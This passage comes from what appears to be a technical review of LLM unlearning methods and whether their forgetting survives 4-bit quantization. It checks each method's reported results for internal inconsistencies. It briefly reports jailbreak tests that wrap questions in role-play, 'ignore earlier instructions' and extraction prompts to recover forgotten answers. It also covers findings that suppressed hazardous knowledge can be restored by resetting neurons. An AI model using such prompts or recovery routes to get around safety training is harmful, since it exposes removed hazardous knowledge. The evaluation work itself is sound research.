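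Some of the supporting numbers are hard to explain. When FOM-UL used only the mismatch loss, utility rose from 29.0 to 46.6, even though this loss involves no retain-set examples. Using only the retain loss lowered forget-set recall from 58.0 to 22.8, which would mean that most of the forgetting did not require a forget loss. The paper's average scores for MUSE's News and Books, two unrelated datasets, are also identical in all 32 cases (eight models and four measures), so one set of scores is probably a copy of the other.

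Quantization affected the methods as follows:

| Method | Recall: 32-bit / 8-bit / 4-bit | Utility: 32-bit / 8-bit / 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| GA + retain training | 42.4 / 53.2 / 59.4 | 20.7 / 19.4 / 16.7 |
| NPO + retain training | 20.6 / 31.2 / 36.8 | 23.6 / 20.4 / 20.0 |
| LUNAR | 12.8 / 31.4 / 38.8 | 20.6 / 17.2 / 17.0 |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 / 20.6 / 24.2 | 19.6 / 18.4 / 18.0 |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 / 20.4 / 24.4 | 29.0 / 24.3 / 20.4 |

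At 4 bits, SURE and FOM-UL had almost the same recall, but FOM-UL had started lower, so it lost more of its forgetting. Its advantage in utility shrank from 9.4 points to 2.4. (The paper's discussion gives a 4-bit recall of 1.22%, but its results give 24.4.) For every method in the table, most of the rise in recall had already occurred at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no change at that precision, and 8-bit bins are 16 times narrower than 4-bit bins, so they should preserve far more of the update. Something other than the loss of small changes may therefore have raised recall here.

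### Did the selected layers change by more?

*Forgetting Only What Matters* argues that FOM-UL is robust because it makes larger changes in fewer places, and supports this with two measurements. The first, the bin-change fraction, is the share of updated weights that moved by at least half a 4-bit bin. The second is the median change, expressed here in half-bins.

| Method | Moved at least half a bin | Median change (half-bins) |
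|---|---|---|
| GA + retain training | 0.7% | 0.31 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.9% | 0.36 |
| LUNAR | 2.1% | 0.68 |
| SURE with NPO | 2.8% | 0.74 |
| FOM-UL | 5.6% | 1.18 |

The two numbers for FOM-UL contradict each other. If the median change is 1.18 half-bins, at least half of the weights moved by more than half a bin, so the first column should be at least 50%.

The training settings make the median itself doubtful. FOM-UL uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same as ordinary unlearning. With bins 0.0063 wide, the typical width for Llama-2-7B, a change of 1.18 half-bins is 0.0037. A weight would need about 370 steps in the same direction to move that far, so its gradient could almost never change sign. FOM-UL runs for five epochs with 16 examples per step, so 370 steps would require a forget set of about 1,200 examples.

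The reported update size and memory use are also hard to reconcile with the size of the model. FOM-UL supposedly trains 7 million weights in Llama-2-7B, using 8 GB of memory and taking 20 minutes, compared with four hours for GA on all weights. But each layer contains 202 million weights, and even the smallest attention or MLP matrix contains 16.8 million. The weights alone occupy about 13.5 GB at 16 bits each. The description of the method doesn't mention quantization or training only parts of matrices, which could explain these discrepancies.

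### Recovery through prompts

*Forgetting Only What Matters* also tested whether jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's training, could recover the forgotten answers. It put the questions inside four kinds of jailbreak: role-play, instructions to ignore earlier instructions, direct requests to extract data, and added suffixes. An attack counted as successful if the overlap between the model's response and the forgotten answer exceeded 0.30.

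Jailbreak attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time against FOM-UL, 16.5% against SURE with NPO, 19.8% against LUNAR, 21.4% against MemFlex and 42.8% against GA with retain training. On the same measure, FOM-UL scored 8.7% with ordinary questions, 10.3% with paraphrases and 10.9% with other question formats, so ordinary questions could recover most of what the jailbreaks did. Because the threshold is low, some of these successes may be lucky guesses, and scoring a retrained model would show how many.

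### How a low-rank adapter changes a matrix

A low-rank adapter freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the scaled product of two trained matrices:

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the rank. Each row of the update is a mixture of the rows of *A*, so a low rank limits all the rows to mixtures of the same few patterns. The factor α/*r* scales the whole update.

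Abitante and colleagues used adapters for unlearning with Llama-2-7B. They tried ranks from 16 to 128 and scaling factors (α divided by the rank) of 0.5, 1 and 2. After training, they merged the adapters by replacing $W_0$ with $W'$ before quantizing the model.

Merging makes this a real test of quantization, because if the adapters stayed separate at 16 bits, the unlearning update would never go through 4-bit rounding. A separate adapter is also easy to remove. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces another adapter-based unlearning method, counts this as an advantage because switching the adapters off restores the original model and simplifies debugging. However, if a developer releases the weights, anyone could switch the adapters off and recover the forgotten knowledge.

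A merged adapter changes nearly every weight in its matrix. The change to the weight in row *i* and column *j* is

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} B_{ik}A_{kj}$$

With rank 1 and a scaling factor of 1, let *B* be the column (1, 2) and *A* the row (3, 4). The update has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Changing the 3 in *A* to a 5 alters the whole first column of the update, so training cannot adjust one weight without changing others. An entry is zero only if the products summed to give it are all zero or cancel.

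Abitante and colleagues put adapters on every attention and MLP matrix. At rank 16, the adapters have about 40 million trainable parameters, but merging them can change all 6.5 billion weights in those matrices. They argue that adapters can concentrate the update in specific layers, but they did not restrict the adapters this way in their experiments.

### Why adapters might survive rounding

The other argument, made by Abitante and colleagues, is that the low rank protects the model's general abilities, which permits learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or more and therefore larger changes. They used 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴.

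But these rates apply to *A* and *B*, not to the merged weights. In common implementations, *B* starts at zero and *A* starts with random values of about 0.01 for a matrix of this size. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the first step moves each entry of *B* by 10⁻⁴. With rank 16 and a scaling factor of 1, each merged weight then changes by the sum of 16 products of about 10⁻⁶. These products have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving a change of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is less than the 10⁻⁵ of an ordinary unlearning step. At the other end of the search range, with a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴, rank 128 and a factor of 2, the first step changes each merged weight by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Later steps have more effect as both matrices grow. So whether adapters change the weights more depends on the settings, and the published tables contain only benchmark scores, not weight changes.

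Adapters could also help by avoiding repeated rounding. When the full weights are stored in bf16, rounding may erase every small step. The entries of *B* start at zero, where bf16 values are very close together, so small steps can accumulate, and merging then rounds only their total. This would preserve more of the update even if the changes were no larger than usual.

### Results with adapters

The table compares adapters with ordinary training of all weights on Books. Each cell gives the score before and after 4-bit quantization.

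| Books | VerbMem | Questions on the novels | PrivLeak | Questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 / 94.8 | 47.1 / 36.4 | −57.3 / −60.4 | 69.6 / 51.1 |
| GA + retain training | 0 / 0 | 36.3 / 28.8 | −24.0 / −23.7 | 68.7 / 53.8 |
| with adapters | 0 / 0 | 37.7 / 26.4 | −3.8 / −3.8 | 61.9 / 53.2 |
| GA + KL | 0 / 0 | 34.6 / 23.6 | −24.7 / −25.7 | 62.1 / 44.1 |
| with adapters | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | −3.7 / −5.9 | 62.2 / 50.3 |
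| NPO + retain training | 54.6 / 41.2 | 33.4 / 25.6 | −56.4 / −58.5 | 60.1 / 50.2 |
| with adapters | 22.7 / 20.3 | 36.6 / 36.6 | −60.1 / −58.9 | 59.7 / 58.1 |
| NPO + KL | 51.4 / 38.7 | 31.2 / 26.0 | −55.8 / −57.9 | 60.3 / 48.5 |
| with adapters | 16.8 / 17.0 | 26.5 / 24.3 | −61.3 / −56.9 | 41.8 / 42.0 |

Quantization restored almost no forgotten knowledge in the ordinary runs, so adapters had almost no reversal to prevent. Their main benefit was reducing the utility lost at 4 bits. The largest gain was for NPO with retain training, where the score on questions to keep rose from 50.2 to 58.1. For GA with retain training, the adapter run lost less utility but ended no better, because it had started lower.

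GA with the KL term gave the best overall result. Recall was near zero on both forget-set measures, PrivLeak was close to its ideal value, and utility was higher than with ordinary training. However, it scored 0 on questions about the novels, well below the 28.9 of MUSE's retrained model.

The results on News were worse. GA with retain training and adapters had a VerbMem score of 40.2 at 4 bits, close to the quantized original model's 46.4, so it had forgotten little. With NPO and retain training, adapters raised utility at 4 bits from 44.0 to 46.4 but also raised VerbMem from 23.9 to 37.8. With NPO and the KL term, adapters raised VerbMem from 22.1 to 28.2 and lowered utility from 44.8 to 40.0.

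Other studies have compared adapter ranks. *LUNE* (2025), which trains adapters on negative examples, tested ranks from 2 to 32. Forgetting and utility generally both improved as the rank rose, mostly between 2 and 16, and ranks of 8 or 16 best balanced these gains against efficiency. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025), which uses adapters to estimate an update for the full model, found that forgetting improved as the rank rose from 2 to 16, while utility stayed almost flat on MUSE and fell slightly on WMDP and RWKU.

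*Stable Forgetting* (2025) passes adapter weights through a bounded function, a form of regularization that prevents runaway growth. However, a tight bound would also prevent the large changes that Abitante and colleagues aim for. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that uses Fisher information to initialize adapters, so that training prioritizes the weights that matter most for the targeted knowledge.

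### A margin in place of a small region

Mishra and Mehreen tried to make updates cross bin boundaries without restricting them to part of the model. Their method, QUAIL, trains all weights at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and adds a *hinge loss* to GA with retain training. For each forget-set example, it compares the output scores of the new model, $z'_k$, with those of the original, $z_k$. If $d_k$ is the size of the difference for token *k*, the loss is an average over all possible next tokens:

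$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \text{average}_k \; \max(0,\; 0.5 - d_k)$$

The loss penalizes every score that has moved by less than 0.5. Many small weight changes can add up to move a score this far, so it doesn't follow that weights must change by at least half a bin, as Mishra and Mehreen argue. An output score in Llama-2-7B is a weighted sum of 4,096 values. If those values are about 1 in size, changing each weight in the right direction by 0.00012, about a fiftieth of a typical 4-bit bin, moves the score by 0.5.

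The margin also does not guarantee forgetting. Raising every output score by 0.5 would bring the hinge loss to zero without changing the model's predictions, which depend only on the differences between scores.

The full loss is a weighted sum, $\alpha L_{\text{forget}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{retain}} + \gamma L_{\text{hinge}}$. The experiments set α to 1, 5 and 20, which would make the weight on the retain loss zero or negative. The printed forget loss also has the same sign as an ordinary training loss, so the code presumably uses a different form.

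Mishra and Mehreen single out the setting α = 5, γ = 8 as the best on News:

| News, 16-bit / 4-bit | VerbMem | Questions on the articles | PrivLeak | Questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.2 / 36.2 | 64.4 / 54.4 | −99.8 / −99.8 | 53.9 / 47.7 |
| GA + retain training | 0 / 24.4 | 24.3 / 49.5 | 109.6 / −79.0 | 0.7 / 49.0 |
| QUAIL | 26.1 / 35.0 | 54.7 / 49.7 | 0.6 / −99.8 | 54.7 / 50.2 |

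The paper emphasizes its near-zero PrivLeak score, but quantization returned the score to the original model's value. At 4 bits, the unlearned model was close to the quantized original on every measure.

A second experiment used tweets labeled for misinformation. The original model had a VerbMem score of 16.2. After unlearning, the score was 17.7 without the hinge loss and 17.5 with it. Neither model had forgotten anything by this measure, so the small changes after quantization cannot be used to judge robustness.

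Another margin-based method, from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, did much better. Verbatim recall stayed low on both MUSE datasets after 4-bit quantization. Quantization raised the score on questions about the News articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the quantized retrained model's 35.4. On Books, it lowered the score by 5.4 points to 25.5, close to the retrained model's 24.4.

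### The cost in utility

SURE and the adapter study used the same Books dataset and the same four combinations of losses. At 4 bits, the adapter models scored between 7 and 15 points higher than SURE on questions about knowledge the models were meant to keep. The original models in the two studies scored almost the same at 4 bits (50.5 and 51.1), so the starting point doesn't explain the gap. However, the adapter models did not always forget as much. With NPO and retain training, the adapter model scored 36.6 on questions about the novels, the same as the quantized original, while SURE scored 24.4.

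Questions from the retain set also can't detect the kind of damage that SURE did in its worst case, where the model kept its knowledge of the fan encyclopedia but lost its general trivia knowledge. Abitante and colleagues measured utility only on the retain set. With NPO and retain training, their adapter model scored 7 points higher on that set than the quantized original, so training had strengthened the retain-set answers. A test such as TriviaQA would be needed to show whether other knowledge declined.

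FOM-UL preserved utility best before quantization, but quantizing to 4 bits lowered its score by 8.6 points from 29.0. The score for SURE with NPO fell by 1.6 points from 19.6. The comparison again used only retain-set questions.

QUAIL's utility at 4 bits was between 45.6 and 52.5, compared with 47.7 for the original model, but only because the forgotten knowledge had also come back. Before quantization, five of its ten settings brought VerbMem below 2 but had utility between 0 and 31.5. The other five kept utility above 43 but had VerbMem between 26 and 35, compared with 42.2 for the original.

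## Forcing each change in a circuit past the rounding threshold

SURE and the adapter methods use higher learning rates to get larger changes, but they don't set a minimum size for the change to a single weight. MANSU (mechanistic-aligned null-space unlearning), which Sadhu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, trains a few MLPs at a very low learning rate, then enlarges every small change to a fixed minimum size meant to survive 4-bit rounding.

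### The procedure

For Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP's biology questions, MANSU works as follows:

1. Rank the 32 MLPs with EAP-IG, select the top five, and freeze the rest of the model.
2. Use 100 retain-set examples to estimate the Fisher value (the sensitivity of the retain-set predictions) for each weight in these MLPs.
3. Train for up to 30 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, using gradient ascent on the forget set and a KL term with a weight of 200. At every step, set the gradient to zero for weights whose Fisher value exceeds a cutoff.
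4. Choose the saved model with the lowest forget-set accuracy among those whose MMLU score has fallen by no more than 0.08.
5. Compare each weight with its original value. If its change $u_i$ is smaller than a floor δ of 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, enlarge it to δ in the same direction:

$$u_i \leftarrow \delta \cdot \text{sign}(u_i) \quad \text{if } 0 < |u_i| < \delta$$

Changes of +0.00003 and +0.0000002 both become +0.00084. Unchanged weights keep their original values. The whole procedure takes about 45 minutes on one GPU, compared with 18 for NPO.

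Sadhu and colleagues give two different cutoffs for the mask in step 3. Their algorithm uses the 99th percentile of the Fisher values, which would freeze 1% of the weights in the five MLPs. Their list of settings uses a tenth of the average value, which could freeze most of those weights. The second cutoff fits the final count of changed weights better. Only 3.2% of the model's weights change, which is 29% of the weights in the five MLPs. A mask that froze 1% would let nearly all of those weights change.

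They chose not to use low-rank adapters because an adapter's update starts at zero, and enlarging a zero change would require dividing by zero. But the floor applies only after training and skips unchanged weights, so it could also work on a merged adapter.

### The retain theorem

Sadhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the retain loss can rise, starting from the same approximation as their budget bound, $g^\top u + \tfrac{1}{2}u^\top H u$. The *null space* of the curvature matrix $H$ contains the directions in which the loss does not curve. If the update stays in the null space, the second term is zero, and the rise is at most the length of the gradient times the total size of the update. When only some weights can change, only their part of the gradient counts. That part cannot be longer than the whole gradient, so the limit is at least as tight as for an update of the same size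 to the entire model.

The theorem holds for any subset of weights, including a random one, so it gives no reason to prefer the MLPs that EAP-IG selects. It also compares updates of equal size, but the floor makes MANSU's update unusually large. If 3.2% of the model's weights each change by 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, the total size is about 13.5, whereas gradient ascent on all the weights produced an update of 0.11. The theorem's limit grows in proportion to this size, so MANSU's limit could be much looser than gradient ascent's even though MANSU changes fewer weights.

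The floor can also push an update out of the null space. Suppose a retain-set answer depends on *a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are weights. Raising *a* by 2 units and lowering *b* by 1 leaves the answer unchanged. If the floor makes both changes 3 units, the sum falls by 3. Masked weights stay protected because the floor does not change them, but the mask works on each weight separately and cannot preserve such combinations.

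### What the floor guarantees

The survival lemma is simpler: a weight that moves by at least the width of its bin must end up in a different bin. It applies only if the floor is at least as large as the bin in question, and NF4's bins vary in width. Sadhu and colleagues calculate the floor from a typical scale of 0.015 (the largest weight in a group), the narrowest gap between NF4 levels, and a safety margin that they set below 1:

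$$\delta = 0.015 \times 0.0796 \times 0.704 \approx 8.4 \times 10^{-4}$$

They acknowledge that a margin below 1 removes the strict guarantee, and that weights in wider bins have no guarantee in any case. The table shows how likely a change of this size is to move a weight into another bin, assuming weights are evenly distributed within their bins and the scale stays the same.

| Level the weight rounds to | Bin width (share of scale) | Chance with margin 0.704 | Chance with margin 1 |
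|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 66% | 93% |
| 0.0796 | 0.080 | 70% | 99% |
| 0.3379 | 0.097 | 58% | 82% |
| −0.6962 | 0.237 | 24% | 34% |

Even a margin of 1 is slightly too small near zero to guarantee that a change crosses the rounding threshold, because bin boundaries lie halfway between levels and the bins there are a little wider than the narrowest gap. The chosen margin doesn't guarantee a crossing in any bin.

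Sadhu and colleagues say that the strict guarantee would cover the 65% of weights whose absolute value is at most 0.0796 times the scale. They also report that the average absolute weight is 0.60 times the scale. These figures can't both be right, because if 65% of the weights were that small, the average would be at most about 0.40 times the scale, even if all the others were as large as possible.

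Measurements by Yuan and Yuan suggest that fewer weights are near zero and the bins are wider. They found that 25% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B lie within 0.0039 of zero, whereas a scale of 0.015 would put 65% of the circuit's weights within 0.0012. If the weights follow a normal distribution with the spread that the 25% figure implies, the largest weight in a block of 64 is typically about 0.03. The bins near zero would then be about 0.0025 wide, three times the floor, and only about a third of the enlarged changes would cross a boundary there.

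The code may use a different floor from the stated 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. Sadhu and colleagues write that the code divides the range of a matrix's weights by 16, which would give the stated floor only if the range were 0.0134. Weights spread evenly around zero would then be no larger than 0.0067, but their reported average size is 0.009. The actual floor was therefore probably larger than the stated one, which would make updates more likely to cross the rounding threshold but also change the model more.

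Counting the weights whose stored 4-bit values changed would settle how often the floor works, but Sadhu and colleagues do not report that count.

### Training supplies only the signs

Under MANSU's training settings, the floor determines the size of almost every change. Thirty steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ should move a weight by less than 0.00004. The floor is more than 20 times larger, so every weight that changes should differ from its original value by exactly the floor.

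The final update therefore changes each weight in the circuit by the same amount, up or down, whether the weight moved in the same direction at every step or drifted slightly because of noise in the gradient. The method also chooses which model to save before applying the floor, so the MMLU limit in step 4 tests a model whose weights have moved less than a twentieth as far as the final model's.

These numbers also help resolve a contradiction in the description of the floor. The algorithm enlarges small changes, but according to an appendix, it resets them to zero and keeps only those that crossed the floor during training. With the stated settings, no change could have crossed the floor, so resetting would have restored the original model. MANSU's models did forget, so the procedure must have enlarged the changes, unless the stated settings are wrong.

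Sadhu and colleagues do not specify the format in which MANSU's training program stored weights. If it was bf16, the floor would be much less useful. By Yuan and Yuan's rule, bf16 rounding at this learning rate would block changes to all weights larger than about 0.0005. The remaining weights are so close to zero that most would stay in NF4's zero bin even after the floor enlarged their changes, at least in a block whose largest weight is 0.03. Quantization would then bring back much of the forgotten knowledge. It did not, so the program probably stored the weights more precisely.

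### Results on the two main models

The table compares MANSU with NPO on WMDP's three subjects. The forget-set scores are accuracies before and after NF4 quantization, and random guessing scores 0.25. The MMLU scores were measured before quantization.

| Model and subject | Original | NPO | MANSU | MMLU: original / NPO / MANSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.763 | 0.443 / 0.423 | 0.430 / 0.390 | 0.603 / 0.563 / 0.573 |
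| Llama-3.1-8B, chemistry | 0.533 | 0.253 / 0.227 | 0.333 / 0.307 | 0.603 / 0.538 / 0.584 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 0.477 | 0.340 / 0.343 | 0.323 / 0.313 | 0.603 / 0.568 / 0.586 |
| Qwen-3-8B, biology | 0.803 | 0.283 / 0.320 | 0.617 / 0.581 | 0.741 / 0.492 / 0.729 |
| Qwen-3-8B, chemistry | 0.560 | 0.237 / 0.237 | 0.307 / 0.274 | 0.741 / 0.515 / 0.714 |
| Qwen-3-8B, cybersecurity | 0.537 | 0.360 / 0.393 | 0.497 / 0.464 | 0.741 / 0.715 / 0.721 |

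NPO and MANSU lowered Llama's accuracy on the biology questions by almost the same amount, 0.320 and 0.333, although Sadhu and colleagues write that NPO achieved only half of MANSU's forgetting. MANSU's advantage was slightly larger after quantization.

NPO reduced Llama's chemistry accuracy to the level of guessing, while MANSU left it 8 points above that, but NPO did more damage to the MMLU score. Quantization lowered the chemistry scores of both unlearned models by about 0.027, although NPO sets no minimum size for its changes.

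MANSU was much less effective on Qwen-3-8B, except in chemistry. On cybersecurity, it removed only 4 points of accuracy, compared with almost 18 for NPO, and the two models' MMLU scores were nearly the same. Quantization restored some of the accuracy NPO had removed, but the quantized NPO model still scored 7 points lower on the forget set than the quantized MANSU model. NPO therefore gave the better result at 4 bits, despite its positive quantization gap.

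For biology, NPO also forgot far more than MANSU, but it lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 25 points. MANSU lowered it by about one.

Sadhu and colleagues also tested the models on Harry Potter text from MUSE. MANSU lowered Llama's score from 0.365 to 0.005, and it was 0.003 after quantization. But all five methods based on gradient ascent or preference optimization scored at most 0.013 before quantization and 0.016 after, so there was no reversal for MANSU to prevent.

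#### How much the models kept

Sadhu and colleagues require an unlearned model to stay within 2 percentage points of the original on the retain set and on general tests. MANSU does not meet this standard in their main experiment, where it lowered Llama's accuracy on the biology retain questions from 0.763 to 0.523. This drop was nearly three-quarters as large as the drop on the forget set. NPO scored 0.503 on the same retain questions. Their summary chart allows a fall of up to 15 points on MMLU and leaves out the retain questions.

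MMLU also favours MANSU to some extent, because MANSU's KL term uses MMLU questions, though not the ones in the test, to keep the model's predictions close to the original's. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, is more independent of MANSU's training. Llama scored 0.560 on IFEval originally, 0.551 after MANSU removed biology knowledge, and 0.528 after NPO.

The comparison may also understate what NPO can do. Sadhu and colleagues ran the other methods on a single GPU with open-unlearning, a public collection of unlearning code. Yuan and Yuan found that this set-up stores weights in bf16 by default and leaves 88–95% of them unchanged. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, NPO reduced the probability of the correct forget-set answer only to 49.7% when weights were stored this way. With stochastic rounding, it reduced the probability to 5.7% and preserved more of the retain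 set.

### Removing the floor, the mask or the circuit

Sadhu and colleagues repeated the Llama biology experiment without each of MANSU's main components:

| Version | Forget set: 16-bit / 4-bit | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MANSU | 0.430 / 0.390 | 0.523 | 0.573 |
| No floor | 0.513 / 0.505 | 0.489 | 0.471 |
| No mask | 0.451 / 0.432 | 0.461 | 0.449 |
| Global projection with floor | 0.697 / 0.710 | 0.448 | 0.443 |

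The version without the floor most directly tests whether unlearning needs the floor to survive quantization. Training alone lowered accuracy by 0.250, with changes that should all have been less than a twentieth of the floor. Quantizing to NF4 then lowered accuracy by another 0.008, whereas rounding away such small changes should have returned it almost to the level of the quantized original. On chemistry and cybersecurity, the quantization gap without the floor was only +0.004 and +0.003.

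Sadhu and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as confirmation that the floor makes forgetting permanent. But the forgetting survived quantization even without the floor, as the crossing calculation predicts for many small changes. The floor did increase forgetting. Accuracy was 8 points lower with it than without it before quantization, and 11 points lower afterwards.

The MMLU result for the version without the floor is hard to explain. Its final model is the one chosen in step 4, which required an MMLU drop of at most 0.08, but the reported drop is 0.132. For that result to be correct, enlarging the changes more than twentyfold would also have had to raise MMLU by 10 points.

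Removing the mask reduced forgetting slightly and lowered the retain and MMLU scores. This supports the idea that some weights in the selected MLPs are worth protecting. It does not test the retain theorem, because the theorem requires an update in the null space and the mask only approximates one.

The last version updated the whole model instead of only the circuit, projecting the gradient updates to avoid harming the retain set, and then applied the floor. The model forgot very little, and accuracy rose slightly after quantization. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to changes that remained below the floor. But the floor is supposed to enlarge every nonzero change, so none should have remained below it. This version also used a different unlearning procedure, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results came from training the whole model.

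### Is a negative gap a sign of permanence?

MANSU's accuracy fell after quantization on all three subjects for both main models. If quantization were equally likely to raise or lower each score, all six would fall only about one time in 64. Sadhu and colleagues argue that NF4 amplifies MANSU's changes by rounding the enlarged weights further in the same direction.

Their proof compares the rounded new weight with the old weight before rounding, which mixes the effect of the update with the effect of rounding the original weight. Even by this measure, a change that crosses two or more boundaries is not always amplified, though they state that it is. On a grid of whole numbers, for example, a change of 2 takes a weight from 0.4 to 2.4, which rounds to 2, only 1.6 from the original weight. If weights are spread evenly within bins of equal width, rounding leaves the average change the same.

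A simpler explanation is ordinary damage from quantization, since rounding can impair what a model knows even if it has never been through unlearning. Yuan and Yuan found that NF4 lowered the original News model's VerbMem score from 57.0 to 50.3, while the score of the retrained model, which had never seen those articles, rose from 20.0 to 20.8. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on TOFU, the probability of the right answer fell from 87% to 70%. FP4 lowered the original News model's score further in Yuan and Yuan's tests, to 46.8.

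The original model's 4-bit score on the same biology questions would show how much of MANSU's 0.040 drop is ordinary damage from rounding. Sadhu and colleagues leave this score out of their main results, saying that the original model would show no drop. For seven other models, they list 4-bit scores identical to the 16-bit scores in every subject, which suggests that they did not measure the 4-bit scores. Rounding may affect multiple-choice accuracy less than verbatim recall, but a loss of a few points in the original model would be enough to explain MANSU's drop.

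### Inconsistent scores

The paper gives three different values for how much MANSU lowered Llama's MMLU score in the biology experiment. The main results imply a drop of 0.030 (to 0.573), the ablation discussion uses 0.075 (to 0.528), and the two sensitivity tables list 0.115 (to 0.488).

The lowest of these scores fits the neighbouring results best. The table shows the effect of the floor's margin:

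| Margin | Floor | Forget set: 16-bit / 4-bit | MMLU | Stated MMLU drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00060 | 0.461 / 0.441 | 0.501 | 0.102 |
| 0.704 (default) | 0.00084 | 0.430 / 0.390 | 0.573 | 0.115 |
| 0.85 | 0.00101 | 0.421 / 0.378 | 0.479 | 0.124 |
| 1.00 | 0.00119 | 0.413 / 0.368 | 0.471 | 0.132 |

In every row except the default, the MMLU score equals 0.603 minus the stated drop. Changing the default score to 0.488 would make MMLU decline steadily both as the floor rises and as the number of trained MLPs increases from 3 to 15, which would remove the puzzling peak at five. But 0.573 is close to MANSU's scores on chemistry and cybersecurity, so the main result could be the correct one.

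If MANSU's score were 0.488, it would be more damaging than NPO, which scored 0.563. Its lead over training five random MLPs would shrink from 10 points to 2, and the apparent benefit of the mask would fall from 12 points to 4.

With the stated 100 forget-set questions, the gap of −0.040 represents only four answers. But many of the scores, including the original 0.763, are consistent with 300 questions rather than 100, which would make the gap 12 answers. MANSU's 4-bit scores on Qwen-3-8B (0.581, 0.274 and 0.464) fit neither number.

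Results for six smaller models raise similar doubts. Sadhu and colleagues report that quantization lowered MANSU's forget-set accuracy for all six in every subject. But when discussing the method's scope, they write that MANSU covers only the two main models and offer to supply results for smaller ones on request. For all six, the MMLU score after unlearning biology also matches the score after unlearning cybersecurity to three decimal places. Separate training runs would rarely agree this closely six times.

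Sadhu and colleagues plan to release their code, test questions and logs once a journal or conference accepts the paper. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public code, revised version or independent replication. Yuan and Yuan cite MANSU as a preprint but do not test it.

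## Does surviving quantization show that the knowledge is gone?

MANSU's floor makes each change large enough to have a good chance of surviving 4-bit rounding. Whether the change removes any knowledge is a separate question. Someone who says that a model has forgotten a fact may be making any of three claims:

1. The model doesn't give the answer when asked.
2. It still doesn't give the answer after quantization.
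3. Nobody can recover the information from the weights.

The third claim implies the other two, lucky guesses aside, but the second doesn't imply the third. Suppose a model recalls a fact through a weight *a* = 0.05, which retrieves it, and a weight *b* = 0.04, which passes it to the output. Unlearning freezes *a* and changes *b* to −0.04, which makes the right answer less likely. Quantization with bins 0.01 wide preserves this change because it spans eight bins. But *a* still retrieves the fact, so restoring *b*, or training any other weight that can use the same signal, brings the answer back.

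Researchers can check the third claim directly in a small enough network. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) uses a two-layer network whose knowledge can be read from its weights. Some of its neurons detect a concept and others suppress false detections, so a method could silence the concept by removing the detecting neurons or by strengthening the suppressing ones. Nobody can read a large language model's knowledge from its weights this way. The available tests can show that knowledge remains, but a model that passes them may still contain it.

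Many unlearned models fail such tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the chance level for four answers, when they had to pick a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, returning several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to put some suppressed answers back in first place.

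These figures group the methods by how they lower the score, so they don't show whether training fewer weights helped.

### Circuit attribution divergence

Sadhu and colleagues recognize that accuracy can't distinguish a dismantled circuit from an intact one whose output a later layer redirects. They propose circuit attribution divergence (CAD) to tell the two apart. It takes the edges of the circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model, scores the same edges again in the unlearned model, and measures how far the scores have moved:

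$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_{e} |s_e(\theta) - s_e(\theta')|}{\sum_{e} |s_e(\theta)|}$$

Here $s_e(\theta)$ is the score of edge *e* before unlearning and $s_e(\theta')$ is its score after. Suppose a circuit has three edges with scores of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, and unlearning changes them to 0.2, −0.3 and −0.1. The scores change by 0.4, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. The absolute values of the original scores add up to 1.0, so CAD is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. Sadhu and colleagues interpret a value near 0 as an intact circuit, a value near 1 as a dismantled one, and a value above 1 as a circuit in which some scores have changed sign.

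A model that unlearning has wrecked can also have a high CAD. The companion measure, activation shift, is meant to expose such cases. For a set *S* of components, it is the average relative change in their activations on the forget set:

$$\text{AS}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\|\text{act}_i(\theta') - \text{act}_i(\theta)\|}{\|\text{act}_i(\theta)\|}$$

A component whose activations had a length of 10 and moved by a distance of 2 contributes 0.2. Sadhu and colleagues calculate the shift separately inside and outside the circuit. They count high CAD with a low outside shift as structural erasure. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's biology questions:

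| Method | Forget-set accuracy | MMLU | CAD | Shift inside circuit | Shift outside circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LUNAR | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.041 | 1.187 | 0.312 |
| GA, three MLPs | 0.547 | 0.483 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.173 |
| GA, all weights | 0.260 | 0.235 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.311 |
| NPO | 0.443 | 0.563 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.509 |
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.573 | 1.143 | 0.412 | 0.138 |
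| SimNPO | 0.250 | 0.295 | 1.433 | 1.433 | 0.870 |

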